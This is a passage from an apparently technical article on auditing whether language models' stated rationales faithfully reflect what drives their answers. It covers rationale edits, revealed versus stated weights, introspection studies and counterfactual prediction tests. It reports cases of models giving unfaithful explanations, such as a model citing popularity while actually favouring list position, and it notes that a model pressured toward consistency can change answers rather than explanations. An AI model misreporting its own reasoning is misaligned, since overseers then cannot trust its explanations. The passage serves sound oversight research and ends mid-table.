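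A model might also behave differently if it noticed that someone had tampered with its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect such changes, and that this ability was about the same for their own chains of thought as for other models'. Suspicion of tampering is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, though a model can reject a false premise without suspecting tampering.

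The opposite error is also possible, because a model may follow an edited rationale even though it didn't need the original one. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues found that replacing the chain of thought with dots rarely changed an answer, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers for every model. A changed answer therefore shows that the text can influence the model, but not that the original text was necessary.

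An auditor can avoid most of these problems by changing the facts of the case as well as the rationale. For example, "a lead engineer left" and "no lead engineer left" are equally believable statements about a software project. If the auditor changes the user's message to agree with the edited rationale, the model has no false premise to reject or contradiction to resolve. The method also suits commercial models, because the auditor can change the message and let the model write its own rationale. Han and colleagues found that these models often have safeguards against editing their reasoning, and that they tended to treat a flawed argument supplied in the conversation as the user's view. Having an observer predict a model's answers to changed questions extends this idea.

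### Testing the reasons in the project example

Without the departure, the extracted model gives 82% instead of 69%. The auditor removes the departure from the user's message and the rationale, removes the old answer, and asks the language model for the probability again. If the answer is still 55%, the departure probably had no effect on it, even though it appeared among the reasons.

The language model's original answer was already below the extracted model's, so the auditor should compare how much each answer changes. Removing the departure doubles the odds, which would raise the language model's answer from 55% to 71%, so it can pass without reaching 82%.

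| Change to the case | Extracted model | 55%, with its odds changed by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 55% |
| No departure | 82% | 71% |
| No news of the beta | 43% | 29% |
| Three in ten such projects ship on time, not six | 39% | 26% |

If the language model's answers were close to the right-hand column, that would suggest it gives each reason about the weight it states, and that the original mismatch came from something else, such as an unstated premise about this project. The rationale would then be largely faithful despite the mismatch. Conversely, a model that answered 69% at first and 69% again without the departure would have produced a match even though the departure, one of its stated reasons, had no effect on its answer.

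The auditor should ask for a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A model that gives full weight to the departure would output "yes, it will ship" at both 69% and 82%, so an unchanged verdict would not show whether the model took the departure into account. The auditor also needs several replies to each version. If replies vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two averages of 20 replies has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 55% to 71% but not a rise of two or three points.

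The choice of rationales to test affects the result as well. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined the practice of testing only correct answers. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit. The rate among correct answers then differs from the rate among all answers by:

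Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive if correct answers follow edits more often than wrong ones do. For example, if 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and 420 of the correct answers and 200 of the wrong ones follow the edit, the rate is 70% among correct answers but 62% overall. On arithmetic problems, Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 points for the model GLM-5.3. Differences in the number of editable operations accounted for about 43% of it.

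The formula also holds if C means that the rationale matched. An auditor who edits only matching rationales learns how often the reasons behind a match affect the answer, which is useful to know before relying on matches. To estimate that rate for all of a model's rationales, the auditor has to edit a random sample of them, including mismatches.

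## Stated weights compared with weights inferred from choices

Removing the departure from one project description shows whether that reason affected one answer. With hundreds of answers, an auditor can also estimate how much each factor usually counts. A factor's *stated weight* is the importance a decision-maker says it gives that factor, and its *revealed weight* is the importance estimated statistically from the decision-maker's choices. The comparison predates language models. In the early 1970s, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, repeated an argument from finance that investment analysts should translate their "vague attitudes, opinions, and reasons into explicit quantities" so that others could test them.

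### Fitting a weighted sum

The simplest extracted model is a weighted sum. It multiplies an option's rating on each factor by that factor's weight and adds the results. In a choice between options A and B, only the differences in their ratings matter.

Suppose a language model chooses between flats rated from 0 to 10 for light and for quiet. It says that light matters twice as much as quiet, so its stated weights are 2 and 1. Its choices suggest something else. When two flats are equally quiet and A is one point lighter, it picks A 62% of the time. When they are equally light and A is one point quieter, it picks A 73% of the time. *Logistic regression* converts such percentages into weights by assuming that the logarithm of the odds of choosing A is a weighted sum of the differences:

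ln [P(A) / P(B)] = w_light × (A's lead in light) + w_quiet × (A's lead in quiet)

The inferred weights are ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5 for light and ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 for quiet, the reverse of the model's stated weights. The options in real choices usually differ on several factors at once, so a program searches for the weights that make all the observed choices most probable.

| A's lead in light | A's lead in quiet | Sum with stated weights | Sum with revealed weights |
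|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 9, so A | 1.5, so A (82% of the time) |
| 3 | −2 | 4, so A | −0.5, so B (62% of the time) |

Both sets of weights favour A when it is five points lighter, so an auditor who tested only that pair would record a match and miss the difference that shows up in the other pair.

Only the ratio between revealed weights can be compared with the model's stated weights. Doubling both revealed weights would raise the 82% to 95% without changing which flat the model chooses more often, so their overall size measures how consistently it chooses. The ratio also depends on the units. A weight per square foot looks small next to a weight per bedroom, so researchers usually divide each difference by the factor's full range.

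The calculation for the software project is also a weighted sum, because multiplying odds means adding their logarithms. The base rate, the departure and the beta contribute 0.405 − 0.693 + 1.099 = 0.811, which is the logarithm of 2.25.

Inferred weights are informative only if the factors vary independently. If light flats are always quiet, a model's choices can't show which of the two qualities influenced the choices. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) randomised the attributes in job candidates' profiles, so each weight measures the effect of one attribute on the score a model gave. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores from Google's Gemini 2.0. Inferred weights can also be stable for a given model. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to language models that judge between two options. Weights from separate halves of the same judge's data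 correlated at 0.91 or higher, compared with an average of 0.61 between different judges.

### What people can report about their own choices

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can describe their own reasoning. In *protocol analysis*, also called the think-aloud method, participants say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem, and researchers reconstruct their steps from the transcript. Such transcripts informed Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, a computer program from around 1960 that modelled human problem-solving (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling up the think-aloud method*). K. Anders Ericsson and Simon later wrote a standard book on using verbal reports as data.

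In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are mostly unaware of what drives their choices and infer plausible reasons afterwards. In their best-known example, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason.

Research on weights seemed to support this view at first. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, report that a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found stated weights usually poor, but that later studies did not confirm this. They wanted a test in which they knew the right weights, so they taught people a formula by example. In their first experiment, nine students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds rated from 0 to 10 on four attributes, and saw the true price after each guess:

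price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + random noise

The students then ranked the attributes and said how many times more important one was than another. In this and a second experiment, prices computed from people's stated weights closely followed prices computed from the true ones. This test is lenient, because carat rating alone correlated with the true price at 0.84, higher than the median of 0.76 for the students' own estimates in the last 50 trials. For three of the nine students, the stated weights fitted their own estimates poorly. They may have learned what mattered without applying it consistently.

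*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used larger samples. In each of three studies, about 300 people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The correlation between stated weights and weights inferred from choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding people who relied on a single attribute, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

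People were also more accurate about their own weights than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that people were not just inferring their weights from those choices. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had ignored some. Their reports of using a particular shortcut were only weakly related to the shortcuts inferred from their choices.

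### Turning spoken reasoning into graphs and programs

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the decline of think-aloud research to the labour of coding transcripts by hand. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, where players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. A language model then wrote Python code that turned each transcript into a *search graph*, in which each node is the set of numbers still available and each arrow is an operation. For example, a player who starts with 2, 3, 4 and 6 might multiply 4 by 6 and move to the state {2, 3, 24}. Subtracting 2 from 3 leads to {1, 24}, and multiplying those gives 24. The graph also includes, as branches, operations that players considered and abandoned, which would not appear in the final equation.

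A program checked each graph for impossible steps, such as using a number that was no longer available, and returned faulty graphs to the language model for correction. An auditor can use the same kind of check on a translated rationale, but it detects only errors that break the rules of the game, so it would miss a legal operation that the player never mentioned. Two of the researchers also coded 50 transcripts by hand. All seven language models agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other, though the best model came close. The human coders took more than eight hours on average to code the 50 transcripts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable transcripts in under two hours for $74.

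Asking people to speak may have changed their reasoning a little. Those who spoke solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for those who worked silently, but this difference could be due to chance. They also took about seven seconds longer. The same problems were hard for both groups.

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's words improve a model of their choices. In the data, 72 people each made 19 choices between risky options while thinking aloud. For each person, a language model proposed programs that might explain the choices, once from the choices alone and once from the choices and the transcript. For 59.7% of people, adding the transcript improved the fit to ten choices kept out of the prompt. It also changed the type of program for 69.4% of people, for example from one that directly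 compares the two options' values to one that first combines gains, losses and probabilities within each option.

The improvement in fit is modest, and the search selected its best program using the same ten choices, so those choices are not a clean test of prediction. Xie and colleagues also do not report how often two searches based only on choices would disagree, which makes the change in structure hard to interpret. Still, when several programs fit the choices, the transcript is evidence about which one the person used.

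### Preferences planted by training

Researchers can train a language model to have a random set of preferences, which they cannot do with a person. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

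Plunkett and colleagues estimated the revealed weights by logistic regression on 50 new choices per character. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. They then asked each model, in separate conversations, how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for a character.

| Correlation of reported with revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
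|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the higher correlations, because the original models' correlations were near zero. Nor could the models have inferred the weights from their own choices, which they had made in separate conversations. For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed each model the planted weights of 50 characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the groups.

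This training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. When the models chose for 100 new characters based on their own assumptions about what each would like, the correlation between stated and inferred weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the revealed weights, and one of 0.75 for about 56%. Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee accurate reports. Suppose a model's revealed weights for three factors are 10, 20 and 30, and it reports 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is 1, but the report makes the factors look almost equally important. If option A is two points better than option B on the first factor, one point worse on the third and equal on the second, B scores higher under the revealed weights but A scores higher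 under the reported ones. An auditor should therefore also check which choices the reported weights imply.

These experiments measure what a model can report when asked for five numbers. A rationale contains only the reasons the model mentions, usually without weights, so a model that could report its weights accurately might still leave them out. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models examined their own processes. Training a model to make Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to describe his preferences, in which case it could report them without examining its own processes.

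### A trace of accurate reports inside the network

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, investigated that possibility with open models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices made by 100 characters, again without training it on reports, and compared two *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved at different stages of training).

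| | Planted and revealed weights | Revealed and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By checkpoint 1000, the model had learned most of the preferences but could barely describe them. It began to report them accurately much later, though its choices had improved only slightly by then. An auditor could not have told whether to trust a model's reports just from knowing that it chose consistently.

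Atkinson and colleagues call the correlation between revealed and reported weights "faithfulness", but it measures only whether a report is accurate. They use "grounding" for the further requirement that the report come from the process it describes, which is closer to what an auditor means by faithfulness.

To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues examined where the network stored the preferences. The model processes text through a series of 64 layers. When they switched off the newly trained parts layer by layer, they found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by checkpoint 3000. In a smaller, 40-layer model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave much more accurate reports than training all 40. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in an early enough layer for the parts that put things into words to use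 it.

The researchers then tested 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to a model's choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning the same pattern and 0 meaning unrelated patterns. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. It also mattered most for choices in the models that reported accurately, but layer 49 mattered most for choices in the others.

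Similarity alone does not prove that choices and reports share a cause. The researchers therefore also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same amount of behaviour.

This test can separate groups of models without anyone reading the reports, but it cannot yet certify an individual model, because the groups' scores overlapped and some accurate models scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately through a process unconnected with its choices. The test was even worse at showing which characters a given model described best, with a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and accuracy.

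The effects of training also varied by model. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports became negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why. In a repeat with Google's Gemma 4 31B, preferences were again found earlier in the network when reports were accurate, but report accuracy either rose together with choice performance or stayed low, rather than rising later.

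### The attribute a model names

Most rationales emphasise a main reason rather than listing weights. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether that reason best explains the choice. They asked four families of models, with more and less reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and each was better than the other on at least one. The model gave its choice and the most important attribute for that choice, as in "A. Safety."

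Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems for each subject and tested it on 100 others. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the *revealed driver*.

The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, so the models' choices did favor some attributes over others. But the attribute a model named as decisive was the one that most influenced its choices only 61.0% of the time. Asking a model in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave about the same match rate, 61.3%.

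Some of these disagreements are harmless. The attribute the model named differed from the one that contributed most to its choice in 42.0% of cases when the two largest contributions were close, compared with 11.0% when one was clearly larger. "Most important" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the attribute with the largest weight overall or the one that contributes most to a particular choice. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.7, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Safety contributes 1.4 to the choice and efficacy contributes 1, so naming efficacy would be correct only in the first sense.

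The regression might also have identified the wrong driver. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the driver revealed by the regression, and removed each of the two in turn. Removing the revealed driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The regression was therefore usually better at identifying what mattered, although the named attribute often had some influence.

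Models rarely gave absurd reasons. When the researchers replaced one of the drug attributes with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. With more reasoning, three of the four model families more often named the attribute that, judging by their choices, mattered most. For GPT-5 nano choosing software, agreement rose from 37% to 55%. Agreement fell for the fourth family, Ministral 3, but that comparison was between two separately trained versions of the model.

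### Graphs recovered from behaviour

A weighted sum treats every factor as acting directly on the answer. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, allow one factor to influence another first. They recover a causal graph of a model's judgements from its responses to altered texts:

1. The model classifies a set of texts, for example by diagnosing patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
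2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and marks which diagnoses each concept supports in each text.
3. It rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time, for instance by deleting a patient's remark that light makes the headache worse. The program keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did.
4. An algorithm for causal discovery uses the resulting data to work out which concepts influence each other and which influence the diagnosis directly.

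Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested how well the concepts with arrows into the answer predicted that answer. For Gemini 2 Flash, these concepts predicted the model's diagnosis with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for other sets of concepts and 33% for guessing. Across three models and three tasks, the advantage over other sets was between two and eight percentage points. This comparison somewhat overstates the graph's advantage, because the other sets included very small ones and excluded any that contained all the concepts the graph had selected.

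The graphs differed between models even when the concepts were similar, so two models can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. An extracted probabilistic model is often a graph too, so an auditor could look for arrows that appear in only one of the two graphs. But the evidence is partly self-reported, because the model itself marks which concepts are present and judges its own rewrites. A model that misdescribes how it reads a text will therefore distort the graph.

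### When the fitted model has the wrong form

A revealed weight is a parameter of a model that the researcher chose, and the decision-maker may have used a different process. *JudgeProfile* states that its weights describe a judge's behaviour and "not its internal computation". Even a close fit doesn't show that the decision-maker used the model's process. Suppose someone always takes the quieter flat and considers light only to break ties. If the ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum with weights of 11 for quiet and 1 for light makes exactly the same choices, because one extra point for quiet adds 11 to the total and a lead in light adds at most 10. No number of choices between such flats could distinguish the two processes, but a think-aloud transcript might.

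In other cases the weighted sum gives wrong predictions. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied two stockbrokers who used 11 factors to rate the growth potential of stocks. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors, so the effect of one depended on the level of another. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants used a full weighted sum. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own decision processes.

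This objection is weakest against the studies with planted preferences, because Plunkett and colleagues and Atkinson and colleagues generated the choices from a weighted sum that the models learned to reproduce closely. For preferences that models already have, researchers can check whether the results hold with a different type of fitted model. Freedman and Toni tried one regression that let a two-level difference count for more or less than twice a one-level difference, and another model that could represent combinations of attributes. The named attribute matched the revealed driver in 61.0% of cases with the original regression, and in 60.9% and 60.5% with the alternatives. The revealed driver was the same as in the original regression in 96% and 93% of cases, so the type of fitted model accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

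#### Fitting weights to the project example

An auditor can distinguish between several explanations of the stated 55% by describing versions of the project with and without the departure and the good beta, and asking the model for a probability each time. The explanations predict different probabilities for these versions.

| Explanation | Neither | Departure only | Good beta only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
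| The reasons as stated | 60% | 43% | 82% | 69% |
| The model always gives a good beta a ratio of 1.63 | 60% | 43% | 71% | 55% |
| It does so only if the lead engineer has left | 60% | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| It takes these projects to be harder than most | 45% | 29% | 71% | 55% |

The last three rows agree on the original case but differ on other cases. In a regression on the log-odds of the answers, the general discount on betas would appear as a smaller weight for the beta, and the belief that these projects are hard would appear as a lower starting point. The discount that applies only after a departure requires an *interaction*, an extra term that counts only when both facts are present.

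A weighted sum that leaves out the interaction would give misleading weights. Fitting it to that row of the table gives a ratio of about 2.2 for the beta and about 0.37 for the departure. The auditor would conclude that the model had misreported both of its stated ratios, 3 and 1/2, even though each is exactly right for a project with only one of the two facts.

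## Predicting the model's answers to changed questions

Fitting weights takes hundreds of answers, but most users have only one answer and the model's stated reasons for it. They may still want to know what the model would say if the case were slightly different. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed versions of a question.

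Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that this study scored observers only on predictions they made with the explanation. Some predictions are easy without an explanation, so Mayne and colleagues had each observer predict twice from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, first without the explanation and then with it.

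gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

Observers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. That is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a normalised gain of 35%. The normalised gain is 0 if an explanation doesn't help observers and negative if it misleads them.

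The explanation also has to be relevant to the changed question. In an example from Chen and colleagues' study, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who follows the reasoning perfectly can still fail to predict the model's answer, because the explanation doesn't give the weight of a dollar bill.

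### How much explanations help

Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven public datasets into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign. Each changed question was another record that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers and predicted the answers of 18 models, four of which were also observers. Explanations made all 18 easier to predict. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B.

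These averages combine very different results across subjects. The normalised gain was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car hit four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction.

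*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a much smaller gain for people. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With language models as observers, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for strong models and about 30 for weak ones. On the questions that people also answered, the language model observer agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A gain measured with machine observers is therefore poor evidence that people will benefit.

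The form of the explanation also affects how well it helps predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared written rationales with *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the input that change the output most when altered. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages.

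| Explanation given to the observer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step rationale written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 10 to 17 points |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | About 2 points |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1 to 1 point |

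Much of the advantage of the step-by-step rationales came from information they contained about the passage. Llama 3 8B's rationales raised the observer's accuracy by 24 points when it was predicting Llama's own answers, and by 18 points on average when it was predicting the other two models' answers. In one case, the changed question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the rationale included the remark that no such office appears in the passage. The observer could use this to predict that the model would decline to answer, without learning anything about how the model reasons.

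Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 28% to 33% with these explanations and 30% to 36% with the models' own. A model's own explanation therefore contains some information that other models' explanations lack, but any competent argument for the same answer provides most of the gain. One reason may be that observers expected too many changes. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it.

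### Behaviour found in real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their system collects a model's responses to real user prompts, picks out something unexpected and edits the prompt to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 of 30. The observer must predict whether such an edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs.

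The models' own explanations did not help any of five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on tens of thousands of explanations from such investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong.

The same two models did much better when they were trained to answer just "yes" or "no" when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was after reading the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the training seems to have taught the two models facts about how they behave without giving them special access to their own processes.

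Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had more success with training. They planted cues in questions, such as the user's opinion, and rewarded chains of thought that let an observer predict what the model would answer without the cue. On a set of logic questions, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that observers detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms after training in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The improvement was about 35 points when averaged over sensitivity and false alarms.

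The improvement was only about 2 points for more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, observers who saw only the original answer also improved. On those two datasets, the training had made the model's answers more predictable without making its reasoning more informative.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in how much an explanation has to cover. Mayne and colleagues' records have about a dozen features or fewer, so an explanation that names a few often includes the one that changes. The cues in Hase and Potts's experiment are a single kind of influence, which a model can learn to mention. A long conversation contains many possible causes, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately selected surprising behaviour. Hase and Potts also made the model's answers to their general changes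 hard to predict, by keeping only questions on which the observer and the model disagreed about the right answer.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer's ability. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations added about 5 points for the two strongest observers and 11 to 12 for the others. A strong observer already predicts well from the question, so a vague explanation adds little and a wrong one can make its predictions worse.

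### When the observer bypasses the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how well an observer can predict a classifier's output without any explanation. The observers were language models, and the classifiers sorted texts, for example film reviews by sentiment or biographies by profession. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

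Observers who saw only the task, the names of the classes and the text to classify scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, an observer has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The observers had seen no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they apparently made the same mistakes independently. Adding explanations changed few predictions. For one set of biographies, two methods' explanations led to the same average score, although one listed "teeth" as a sign that someone was a dentist and the other listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone was not.

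Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then help an observer choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" just by revealing which class is which. Poché and colleagues built a dummy explanation that did only this, and it outscored every real method. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason at length, so larger models might make better use of explanations. But larger models also contain more knowledge about most subjects, which makes it easier for them to answer without using the explanation.

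Comparing predictions with and without the explanation removes only some of this effect. In the project example, almost any observer would predict that the chance of shipping rises if no lead engineer has left. If the observer is unsure at first, the explanation may only remind it of something it already believes about engineers.

### An extracted program as the observer

An extracted program predicts the model's answers using only information about engineers that came from the rationale or the translator. Removing the departure from the question raises the program's answer from 69% to 82% because, according to the rationale, departures are twice as common in projects that slip. If the rationale had included the opposite claim, removing the departure would have lowered the answer.

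Translating a rationale into a program also gives a definite prediction. A literal translation of GPT-5.2's principle about the car returns "don't swerve" whenever the numbers are equal. It has no variable for sex, so it returns the same answer after the swap, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A language model observer might have correctly guessed that GPT-5.2 would spare the women, which would have hidden the fault in the explanation.

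Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this test in *Position*. They argue that many faults in language models, such as sycophancy, can be detected only by comparing responses to related inputs. They therefore want developers to train models with a *consistency function*, which scores a group of inputs and outputs together. One kind of function compares a model's description of its behaviour with its actual behaviour. If the description is a rule or program, the function can run it on each input and deduct a point whenever the result differs from the model's output. For chains of thought, they suggest changing the factors described as decisive and checking whether the model's new answer fits that description.

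They acknowledge that a model can satisfy a consistency function in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness. Hase and Potts's result points to a related risk, that a model under pressure to make its answers and explanations match can change its answers rather than its explanations. Measuring consistency in an audit doesn't create this problem unless a developer then trains on the auditor's score.

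#### What the program cannot predict

A program's lack of background knowledge is a drawback, because rationales rarely cover every change that a user might ask about. If the company halves the project's budget, the three-node model still returns 69%. A sensible reader would expect a lower figure and wouldn't take the rationale to mean that budgets are irrelevant. People had the same difficulty in Hong and Roth's study. One volunteer, asked whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, noted that the explanation assumed "all conditions align" but the new question had changed the conditions.

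The auditor should therefore distinguish between new facts and facts that were in the original message but not in the rationale. The rationale implies nothing about a new budget cut. But if the user's message mentioned something and the rationale doesn't, a reader can reasonably infer that it had little effect. Karvonen and colleagues found a clear exception. A small reasoning model asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. A program based on that stated reason would have predicted no change if the show were moved, but when the researchers moved it to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

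The other problem is that the translator can reintroduce knowledge the program was supposed to exclude. In the project example, the program's answer for a bad beta already depends on rates the translator chose. For vaguer rationales, the translator also chooses the ratios, and a translator who knows about software will choose sensible ones. Accurate predictions may then reflect the translator's knowledge, which is the same bypass at an earlier stage.

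### Scoring an extracted model on changed questions

A scoring procedure can limit both problems by fixing the program in advance and comparing it with one written without the rationale.

1. *Write two programs.* The translator works from the rationale, with the stated answer hidden. A separate run of the same translator writes a second program from the user's message alone, guessing the strength of each factor. Save both before choosing any changes.
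2. *Choose the changes.* List the facts in the user's message. Change some that the rationale calls decisive and some that it omits, and include a few changes to two facts at once, since reasons can interact. Each changed message should still describe a plausible case.
3. *Question the language model.* Put each version to it about 20 times in fresh conversations, and do the same with the original. Ask for reasons every time, because the request can itself affect the answer.
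4. *Run both programs.* If a program has no variable for a fact, it predicts no change.
5. *Compare the changes in log-odds.* Check the direction first and then the size.

An audit needs to test the facts a model omits as well as those it reports, because Zhang and colleagues showed that testing only the reported facts rewards the model for reporting less. It also needs to ask each question more than once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

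Log-odds make the comparison fair when the program and the language model start from different places. The error for each change is the distance between the predicted and observed changes, and the score is:

score = 1 − (total error of the extracted model / total error of the baseline)

This has the same form as the normalised gain, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error rate with the explanation to the error rate without it. The simplest baseline predicts that the model's answer never changes. A baseline that is harder to beat is the program written from the message alone.

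Suppose that the language model's answers average 55% for the original message and that the message-only program guesses ratios of 0.6 for the departure and 2 for the beta, instead of the rationale's 0.5 and 3. The results for the three stated factors might look like this:

| Change to the message | New answer | Observed change in log-odds | Extracted model | Message-only program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
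| No departure | 66% | +0.46 | +0.69 | +0.51 |
| No news of the beta | 35% | −0.82 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
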